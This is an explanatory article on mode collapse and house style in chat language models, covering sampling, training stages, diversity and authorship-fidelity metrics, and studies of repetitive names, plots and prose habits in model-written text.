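# Mode collapse in instruction-tuned language models and why few-shot style imitation often fails

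## What is mode collapse, and how does a chat model come to have a house style?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models learn from an enormous range of human writing, yet the versions that the public uses tend to write in one recognisable manner. Researchers call this narrowing *mode collapse*, meaning that a model's output concentrates on a few typical answers when many would be valid. A model's *house style* is the manner it writes in by default, and it often persists even when the request asks for a different one.

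Davis (2024) recorded a clear case in *ChatGPT*, a set of experiments with metre and rhyme. Davis asked for twenty lines about breakfast in the style of *Paradise Lost*, which is in blank verse (unrhymed lines of iambic pentameter, each with ten syllables, alternately weak and strong). ChatGPT returned 28 rhymed lines in four-line stanzas, with a triple rhythm. When Davis pointed this out, the next attempt had the right number of lines but seven beats in each, and it still rhymed. Davis then asked explicitly for iambic pentameter and blank verse. The metre came out roughly right, but the lines still rhymed ("light" with "night", "embrace" with "place"). Davis made a third correction, specifically about the rhymes and the stanzas, and ChatGPT again wrote rhymed four-line stanzas.

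ChatGPT also produced a correct villanelle, a far more intricate form, so a general weakness at verse does not explain this. In another session, it failed even with a sample in the conversation. It had just printed the opening lines of Longfellow's *Evangeline*, which do not rhyme, when Davis asked for twelve lines in the same metre. It rhymed them, and two corrections did not help. These are single conversations with a model since replaced, but *Bits of Grass* (2023) reports the same pattern in requests for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who wrote mostly free verse. GPT models usually wrote rhymed four-line stanzas even when the prompt ruled them out. Davis described an apparent "complete inability to write blank verse", though whether it is an inability is a large part of the subject.

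### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same request can yield different answers. How much they can differ depends on how the model spreads probability across tokens.

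*Temperature* is a setting that changes the spread at the moment of sampling. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Raising T to 2 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Changing T never changes the order of the tokens. A second common setting, top-p, discards the unlikely tail by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, as *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* explains.

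Raising the temperature may not make a monotonous chat model more varied, because the gap between the top token's score, or logit, and the rest can be too large. If the most likely token starts with a probability of 99.9%, it still has about 96% at T = 2, and a setting high enough to dislodge it would also let in tokens that make no sense. *Generative AI mode collapse* goes further and describes a tuned model's distribution as the same at all temperatures because of "flattened logits". Taken literally, this cannot be right, because equal logits would make temperature irrelevant but would produce random text, not repetitive text.

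Some users can no longer change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets a non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can do so on Haiku 5.5.

### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the stages reward different things.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The model reads a vast body of text and learns to predict each token from those before it. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training maximises the sum, over all positions t in a text, of log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Pretraining therefore rewards predicting whatever people wrote, in whatever style they wrote it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes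 the resulting *base model* as "knowledge without behavior". Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text.

All training after this point is *post-training*, and a model post-trained to answer requests is an *instruction-tuned model*, or chat model. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which rewards the model for giving high probability to chosen example answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes SFT as the same kind of likelihood training on a much smaller, curated set, and says it shapes how the model responds more than what it can do. A request for a poem has countless good answers, but if the training set contains only one, SFT rewards the model for favouring that one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that an unconstrained model minimises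 its error by giving the target answer a probability of one.

*Preference training* rewards answers that judges prefer to the alternatives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a *reward model* that predicts which answer a judge would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. They normally add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, such as the model at the start of this training stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

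Many current systems finish training with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards answers that pass an automatic test, such as whether a proof is valid or code runs. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), one reason to prefer such tests to RLHF where they exist is that a learned reward model introduces noise. When a model is asked to write a paragraph in a given novelist's style, there is no correct answer to test against.

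The Olmo 3 models, which are openly documented, followed this order. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the instruction-following version went through pretraining, two further rounds of work on the base model, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the same order for the three post-training steps. The developers also used models to generate data for SFT and DPO, so the finished model learned to imitate some text that was already machine-written.

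These objectives treat variety differently. Pretraining penalises a model for giving little probability to anything that people wrote. SFT does so only for text written in the manner of its example answers. The usual reward in the later stages scores each answer separately, so a hundred near-copies of one good poem score as well as a hundred different good poems, and only the KL penalty favours keeping the variety. Reinforcement learning also has trouble restoring variety the model has lost because, as *What Broke & Why* observes, it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

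### How a habit becomes a house style

Developers choose some of a chat model's manner. Anthropic, for example, added "character training" to Claude 3's fine-tuning to encourage traits such as patient listening and witty conversation. Other traits are accidental, and OpenAI has traced one of them in detail.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and more frequent still in later versions. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot received 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward designed for that personality during reinforcement learning tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

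This would explain goblins in the Nerdy setting, but not elsewhere. The reward applied only in that setting, yet the habit spread to the whole model. The strongest evidence is that, over the course of training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's outputs as SFT data and the next round of training strengthens the habit. The evidence for this is thinner. A search found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which shows that training could have reinforced the habit this way, but not how much it did. Still, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

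The goblin case shows that a reward can instill a habit nobody asked for, well outside the setting where the reward applied, though a whole style of writing need not arise in the same way. Different training runs should probably leave different habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier findings that models do have distinct habits of this kind, such as Google's Gemma often naming heroines Elara.

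### Mode collapse and model collapse

In statistics, the mode of a distribution is its most common value. The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network can succeed by producing only a few kinds of convincing image. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits may produce excellent 1s and 7s but hardly any other digits. Each image looks realistic on its own, so the fault is noticeable only across many images.

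Reports in 2022 extended the name to language models, and *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* soon disputed their account of the cause. The usage has since settled. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines mode collapse as the tendency of post-trained models to favour a narrow set of responses over the broader space of plausible ones. As with the digits, the problem is rarely visible in a single answer. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as one reason the problem persists, since the default answers look better than before and the drawback shows only across a whole body of output.

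*Model collapse* is a different phenomenon from mode collapse. It is the degradation that occurs when successive generations of models train on text that earlier models produced, and the rarer kinds of writing disappear first. Mode collapse can occur without this, since post-training can narrow a model whose pretraining text was entirely human. The two can also compound each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists training on synthetic data and alignment (the part of post-training meant to make models behave as people want) as separate contributors to the loss of diversity. ChatGPT's prose is also now so common on the web that a model may pick up its style from pretraining alone.

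### What a model writes unasked, and what it can write when asked

The term "mode collapse" still covers two problems, which Dierking and colleagues separate. *Default collapse* is narrowness in what a model writes when the prompt specifies no style or view. *Steerability loss* is a decline in *in-context steerability*, the model's ability to take on a requested style or view from what is in the prompt.

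In their recipe example, an assistant suggests dishes with meat or butter to anyone who asks for dinner ideas. This narrow default does little harm if the assistant switches reliably once the user mentions being vegan. That is default collapse with steerability intact. Another assistant might suggest varied dishes, Ethiopian one day and Basque the next, but keep putting butter in a third of them after the user has said "vegan". This assistant cannot be steered, even though its default has not collapsed. Either problem can occur without the other, and a test that only asks for "a recipe" or "a poem" cannot distinguish them.

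Davis's breakfast poems are a case of low steerability, because the request and the corrections were both explicit. They don't by themselves show a *loss* of steerability, which would require a comparison with the same model at an earlier stage of training.

Researchers also differ in what they emphasize when they use the term. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with a user who wants an email in their own style and supplies samples or a detailed description, from which the model must work out what to do. Dierking and colleagues use it to mean obeying an explicit instruction to take a stated perspective, and their experiments use cultural values as the perspectives. A result about values may not hold for prose rhythm. Style means the vocabulary, syntax, rhythm, form and tone of a text, as distinct from its content. ChatGPT got Davis's content right every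 time, including the bacon, but not the form.

Much of style in this sense is countable. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, counted lines, stanzas, rhymes, pronouns and distinctive words in thousands of poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that the models defaulted to rhymed four-line stanzas in iambic metre, sometimes even when the prompt named another form. When asked for a limerick about social commentary, for example, a model wrote five such stanzas. Style can't always be cleanly separated from content. Walsh and colleagues also found that the models favoured "we" over "I", a grammatical habit that changes who is speaking in the poem.

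### Why examples ought to work

When a model misunderstands a description of a style, the user can show it examples instead. *Few-shot prompting* means placing several examples of the wanted text in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made the term standard. A user might give three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence for the model to translate. To imitate a writer, the user pastes in several of the writer's paragraphs and asks for another.

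People had good reason to expect this to succeed. A page that begins in the style of a Victorian sermon usually continues in that style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer the style from the preceding text. Base models do this readily. OpenAI described GPT-2, its 2019 model, as "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the text it was given.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. In *capability elicitation*, the examples bring out something the model can already do, such as translation, where the right answer is fairly definite and the examples mainly show which task is meant. In *steering*, the examples provide information the model could not otherwise have, such as how a particular person writes. The model must start with many possible ways of writing and shift its probabilities towards the one that fits the samples. A strong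 prior in favour of one answer helps with translation but hinders this shift. Post-training has largely removed the need for examples in capability elicitation, because chat models follow plain instructions. Steering still requires them, and Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were worse at it than the base models they came from.

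## How can narrowness and stylistic fidelity be measured?

Narrowness and stylistic fidelity need different measures. Measures of *diversity* score how varied a set of outputs is, while measures of *stylistic fidelity* compare a text with samples of the writing it should resemble. A model can score high on fidelity and low on diversity. For example, a perfect imitator of Hemingway, asked only for Hemingway, would produce a set with very little variety of style.

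### Counting phrases and comparing meanings

The simplest diversity measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines n-gram diversity as the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. Suppose one story begins "the old lighthouse keeper" and another "the old lighthouse burned". Together they contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. This measure depends only on wording, so two paraphrases of one plot count as varied. Longer texts also tend to score lower because common phrases recur.

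To compare meanings, researchers use an *embedding model*, a neural network that converts a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar texts get similar vectors. The usual measure is then the mean distance over all pairs of outputs:

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ₍<ⱼ₎ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where eᵢ is the vector for output i and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) uses this quantity, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1, and warns that noisy or irrelevant text can raise it.

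Average distance can also conceal repetition. When Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, one program scored among the most diverse on mean distance even though its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The average stayed high because most pairs of molecules were unrelated. A story generator that reused the same twenty plots would look varied for the same reason.

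### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's alternative starts from a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and, in the simplest case, 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities between all n outputs form an n × n matrix K. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the Vendi score is

VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ),

with 0 log 0 taken as 0. The eigenvalues are never negative and they sum to 1, so they behave like probabilities, and the sum in the formula is their entropy. Taking the exponential turns the entropy into an effective number of different outputs, much as ecologists compute an effective number of species.

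For example, if four outputs are identical, every entry of K/4 is 1/4, and the only non-zero eigenvalue is 1. If they form two identical pairs that are unrelated to each other, the matrix has two blocks, each with one non-zero eigenvalue of 1/2. If all four are unrelated, only the diagonal entries are non-zero, and there are four eigenvalues of 1/4.

| Four outputs | Non-zero eigenvalues | Entropy | Vendi score | Mean distance |
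|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three alike, one unrelated | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Two identical pairs | 1/2, 1/2 | log 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| All unrelated | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | log 4 | 4 | 1 |

The Vendi score's advantage over mean distance grows with the size of the set. When a large set is divided evenly among unrelated plots, going from ten plots to twenty raises the mean distance from about 0.90 to about 0.95 but doubles the Vendi score from 10 to 20.

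Real outputs fall between these extremes. Friedman and Dieng used word overlap to score the diversity of sets of five image captions. Captions by five different people averaged 4.88, while five captions from one model, generated by searching for the most probable wording, scored only about three.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, using collections whose variety they controlled. They advise against mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, because the Vendi score and several others tracked the known differences in variety better. Graph Entropy did best overall. On real sentences, however, no measure met their standard, and individual results changed with the embedding model. A small gap on a single score is therefore weak evidence that one model is narrower than another.

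The score also depends on which kind of variety the embedding model captures. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same prompts. The Vendi scores were close with an embedding of meaning (89.0 for people and 83.8 for models), but with an embedding of style the human score was about twice the model score (3.3 and 1.57). The usual semantic test alone would have missed most of the difference. Lexical variety can even rise while semantic variety falls, so a claim that training "reduces diversity" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of diversity.

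### One prompt or many

The result also depends on which outputs go into the set. Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, distinguish variety among several outputs for the same input from "global" variety across different inputs. One model might write a hundred different poems about the sea but reuse the same hundred patterns for every other subject, while another might have a distinctive poem for each subject and write it every time. Pooling all the outputs would make these two cases hard to tell apart. In the essay comparison, the prompts supplied a range of topics, which probably explains why the semantic scores were so close.

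Sampling repeated answers to one neutral prompt tests for default collapse. Testing steerability requires prompts that call for different styles and a check of whether the outputs differ accordingly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave models the openings of stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a self-publishing site. The difference in style between these sources was more than 90% smaller in the fully post-trained model's continuations than in the human originals.

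Neither kind of score establishes how much variety there should be. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, propose asking what distribution a model produces and what distribution it should match. The target is known for a simulated coin toss, but for short stories the best available substitute is usually a collection of human stories, so the result depends on whose stories they are.

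### Diversity that consists of errors

Noise, such as random letters, can score high on diversity metrics. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge this for the Vendi score, and it is also true of n-gram counts and mean distance. This matters when researchers compare base models with chat models, because a base model's output is often off-task or incoherent, which can raise its diversity score.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only variety among acceptable outputs, which they call *effective semantic diversity*. In its simplest form, this is the number of different valid outputs divided by the number of attempts. If a base model writes 32 programs and only six run, each doing something different, it scores 6/32, or 19%. If 28 of a chat model's 32 programs run but they do only 14 different things, it scores higher, at 14/32,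 or 44%, even though half of its working programs are redundant.

The researchers applied the idea to 108 open-ended programming prompts, which specified the input but left the program's purpose free. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on every input, so nobody had to judge quality or similarity. Base models looked the most varied when measured by embedding distance alone. Preference-tuned models scored higher on effective semantic diversity than both base models and models with SFT only, because many more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models' output was more repetitive than the SFT models'.

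The main statistic for code is a pairwise version of the score, and as printed, its formula oddly counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that produced 16 broken programs and 16 copies of one working program would get 52% by this formula, but only 3% by the simple count. The sizes of the differences in code therefore deserve some caution.

Stories can't be checked by running a test, so Shypula and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. They then multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality of each. Preference-tuned models were 4.6 standard deviations less varied than base models before this adjustment, but 1.5 more varied after it. The direction of the result therefore depends on the judge's quality ratings. This is a serious weakness because language-model judges may be biased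 towards text written by language models, as Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catch Me If You Can?*. If GPT-4.1 mini gives higher ratings to the typical style of preference-tuned models, some of their apparent gain in useful variety comes from that bias.

Quality-adjusted diversity is the right measure for someone who wants many usable ideas from a fixed number of attempts. Comparing only valid outputs is more informative for judging whether a model's good answers have become more alike. By that comparison, preference training still narrows the output, at least on code.

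### Recognising an author

Methods for measuring stylistic fidelity come largely from forensic linguistics. One is *authorship attribution*, which tries to identify which of several known authors wrote a text. Researchers train a classifier on the authors' genuine writing, then check whether it attributes an imitation to the target author. Wang and colleagues used attribution in a four-part test of how well models imitate everyday authors. They first checked their classifiers on human text, and the true author was among the top five guesses 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the genre.

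Attribution scores can reflect topic rather than style. The news portion of the test had 50 journalists, so random guessing would put the right one in the top five 10% of the time. When GPT-4o mini wrote with five samples of a journalist's work, that journalist ranked in the top five 87% of the time. When it had only a summary of the article's content, the figure was 86%, even though it had seen none of the journalist's writing to imitate. The journalists covered different subjects, and the summary alone was nearly enough to identify them.

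*Authorship verification* asks whether the same person wrote two texts. One method measures the distance between their style embeddings and accepts the pair if the distance is below a threshold. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set this threshold using thousands of pairs of Amazon reviews. No reviewer in that collection wrote twice about the same product category, so shared topics are a less likely explanation for a match. Copying could still explain one, so a test of fidelity also needs a check for copied text. Gemini 3 Pro passed the test far more often than the other models they tried, but under the simpler of two prompts its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the samples. The reviewers' own texts had 58 such matches with each other.

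The embedding model they used was trained to tell Reddit authors apart. It also worked well on Amazon reviews, but those are informal web prose too, so the result is weak evidence that the model would work on a Victorian novel. Machine-written text may be even further from its training data, since embedding models usually learn from human writing, as Shypula and colleagues note.

*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) compares authors without a fixed embedding. It trains a separate language model on each author's work. The distance between two authors is how much worse each author's model predicts the other's work than its own author's, averaged over the two models. The method still picked the right author when works by the same person differed in theme.

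A more transparent approach counts features such as sentence length, punctuation and types of word, and builds a profile of the author from them. The *Mahalanobis distance* from a text to that profile is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the text's list of feature values, μ the author's average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average. If an author's texts average 20 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 2, a text averaging 26 is three units away. For an author whose standard deviation is 6, it is only one unit away. Estimating Σ for many features takes a lot of writing, and when Wang and colleagues tried the method on genuine texts, only 69% to 82% were closest to their own author's profile.

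### Comparing whole distributions

A text that matches the author's average on every feature has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so a model could repeat one such paragraph a hundred times and score better than the author's own texts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore also counts output as a failed imitation when it is much more uniform than human writing.

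*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can catch this failure because it compares two whole sets of texts. If x and x′ stand for texts by the author, y and y′ for imitations, and k for a similarity function, then

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y).

When the two sets come from the same distribution, similarity within each set matches similarity between them, and the terms cancel. A hundred identical imitations are more similar to one another than to the author's varied texts, so the result stays above zero. With a suitable kernel k, the true value is zero only if the distributions are identical.

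Small samples rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, so the measure needs a baseline. To get one, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, repeatedly compared two sets of human texts on 67 grammatical and lexical features. With 600 texts in each set, the squared MMD between human samples was at most about 0.0025, and every chat model they tested was further from the human texts than that. Samples of 50 texts gave much less stable results, which is a problem when studying an author who left only a dozen essays. Nieth and colleagues also caution that the texts closest to the human distribution need not be fluent or tell a convincing story.

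Researchers can also test whole sets of texts with a classifier. They train it on equal numbers of genuine and imitated texts, then try it on new ones. If its accuracy is 50%, which is chance, it cannot tell the imitations from the originals, though a stronger classifier might.

High classifier accuracy can also be misleading. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to identify which of seven sources, six models and human authors, had written a review, and the classifiers were about 87% accurate. The most useful features included contractions such as "it's" and "don't". Several of these appear twice in the published list, most likely because the classifiers treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, part of their accuracy came from typographic differences that a user could remove with search and replace.

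Commercial AI detectors are also classifiers, but they predict whether a machine wrote a text, not whether it resembles a given author's work. Even as tests of human-likeness, they may be biased against some models. Wang and colleagues ran imitated news articles through the detector GPTZero, which classified 31% of those by Google's Gemma 3 as human, but fewer than 0.1% of those by GPT-4o. They suspect that GPTZero is tuned to catch OpenAI's models. If so, the gap is weak evidence about which model writes more like a journalist.

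## What does the house style look like in prose, and do different models share it?

Chat models have recognisable habits at every level of their prose, from sentence grammar to story plot. Nearly all models share some of these habits, but other habits differ enough between models to identify which one wrote a text.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared human and model prose on the same subjects and in the same genres. They started with 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and television scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style and tone, and compared the answer with the second passage. To do so they counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. Some of the clearest differences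 for GPT-4o were these:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "…, evading Show's heavy blows" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he left surprised her" | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation (noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "salt and pepper" | 1.9 |
| Passive with no agent | "the window was broken" | about 0.5 |

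The result is dense, noun-heavy prose, even in genres that call for something else. Llama 3 had similar habits, but only after post-training. Its base models used most features at close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23% of its passages, about 155 times the human rate, including in passages well outside fiction. Since every prompt included a sample to match, these figures partly reflect how hard the models are to steer, not only their default style.

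The same tendency appears in text that people write with a model's help. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with models had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when a model made only minimal edits to an existing essay, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. People who revised essays themselves typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

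GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and newer models have added other habits. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied constructions that slow human readers down, using text from nine recent models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Compared with human writing, all nine used rare word combinations more often and more often gave a lifeless subject a verb that normally needs a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). Most also stacked up more nouns in conversation.

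Clark and colleagues used film subtitles as their human baseline for chat, which are a poor match for a chatbot's answers. To avoid this problem, they also machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which gave them a paraphrase with roughly the same content, and counted again. Many of the difficult constructions disappeared. This alone would be weak evidence, since translation tends to normalise anyone's prose, but the translation had little effect on the word combinations in text from the Llama models or the Olmo 3 base model, and a large effect on text from Olmo's reasoning version. The effects were smaller in essays than in long conversations. Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards compression that makes text harder to read. When they fine-tuned a model with a penalty on length, it shifted towards shorter, less humanlike constructions.

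Prose can contain rare wording and still be repetitive. According to *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), models have a smaller vocabulary than people and repeat phrases more. A model can also habitually use a phrase that people rarely use. For example, Claude Opus 5 described a test as "verified red against the original" and used that wording four times in a single conversation.

Surface habits can change with a single release. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions, though the confidence intervals were clearly separate in only eight. GPT-5.4 used fewer em-dashes, which had long been popularly seen as a sign of machine writing. Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *llm style*, lists a 2026 study by Mansfield and colleagues in which GPT-4o expressed more approval and admiration than human writers, while GPT-5's writing was emotionally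 flatter.

Models share some stylistic tendencies, but each family also has its own habits. GPT-4o joined clauses with words like "and" less often than people did, while the Llama 3 models did so more often. A classifier that Reinhart and colleagues trained on the 66 features seldom labeled a model's text as human, and most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. When Gupta and Ishihara plotted product reviews by six newer models, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster.

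### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for a story without specifying the characters, setting or plot. They used five versions of the request, including "Write a story", and sampled each 1,000 times per model, for 20,000 stories in all. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one place (a lighthouse) and seven occupations, such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian. More than half the stories had a lighthouse, and 56% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

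Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so the high coverage is partly a result of that choice. Some of the words, such as "baker" and "mayor", are also ordinary. But this can't explain why "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels, or "lighthouse" about 550 times. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 7B Think | Published novels |
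|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

The models differ little in their use of lighthouses but more in their choice of names, although Hamilton and Mimno describe little difference between the models. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's writing, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's, while Claude rarely used any of the three.

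Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's public training data for the source of these words. The words were rare in the pretraining text, even in the part that a classifier identified as fiction. They were more common in the post-training stories, where "Elara" occurred 108 times per million words, though only about 3,000 of nearly 79,000 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share of stories with at least one of them rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno therefore identify preference data as the likely source.

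This is a correlation, since they did not retrain a model without those stories. Where the data paired an accepted answer with a rejected one, they counted only the accepted answer, so it is unknown whether accepted stories had more lighthouses than rejected ones, which is what matters for DPO. The causation may also run partly the other way, because some of this data is machine-written and its Elara stories may come from a tendency that other models already had.

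It is also unclear why 4% of the stories should influence what models write more than the other 96%. Much of the rest is fan fiction or adult material, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment teaches models to avoid both, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. Another possible explanation is typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text. In *llm style*, Reinhart suggests a more direct test, which is to find the training stage at which Olmo starts writing about Elara and then alter the data.

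### The same plots

Banning overused names would not change what happens in the stories. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared the plots and storytelling of 10,272 human short stories from published books with those of stories by five models. They had a model infer a writing prompt from each human story, gave that prompt to the five models, and used Gemini 3 Flash to answer 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time.

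Even without the questions about style, a classifier distinguished human stories from machine ones with a macro-F1 of 93.2% (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and weights both classes equally). The models' stories more often explained their themes outright and kept to a single tidy plot, while human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. The models had individual habits too: Claude's plots escalated little, and GPT's often relied on gossip. The classifier scored 68.4% when identifying the source as human or one of the five models. Editors had selected all the human authors, so the gap might be narrower for ordinary writers.

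Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used amateur writing instead. They took 44 prompts and popular human stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit forum, and had ten models write to the same prompts. Annotators read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. Two people judged each of 100 sets and agreed on 86% of them.

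Annotators picked a model's story over a human's 91% of the time when a different model had written the reference. When a person had written the reference, they still picked a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, but that figure comes from only 11 sets, too few to rule out chance.

A larger automated comparison showed the same pattern. GPT-5 broke each story into its themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared the results. This method matched the annotators' choices 82% of the time. A model's story was closer to a human story than to another model's story in only 9% to 17% of comparisons. A human story was closer to another human story than to a model's story in 31%.

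Human stories resemble machine stories more than they resemble each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel's explanation is that the strongest models write a generic, average version of the story. Two people who depart from the obvious plot in different directions can end up further from each other than either is from it.

They also tested some common remedies. In one, the models took turns writing, with all the earlier stories in the prompt and an instruction to be as different as possible. Each model's stories became less like its own earlier ones, but they still resembled other models' stories far more than human ones. This is weaker evidence that the remedy failed than it sounds, because the method records only which of two stories is closer, not how close it is. The models' stories could have become much more varied without changing the result.

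Thennal D K and Hatzel tested temperature on versions of Olmo 3 7B from different points in post-training. They measured self-similarity, the rate at which another story by the same version won the comparison. For the version with only SFT, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered this rate from 99% to 77%. This had little effect on the versions with preference training, and top-p had no consistent effect on any version. They did not try temperatures above 1.0.

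### Similar answers to open questions

The most prominent evidence that different models converge comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though both were versions of Qwen. In the best-known example, the models' metaphors about time formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

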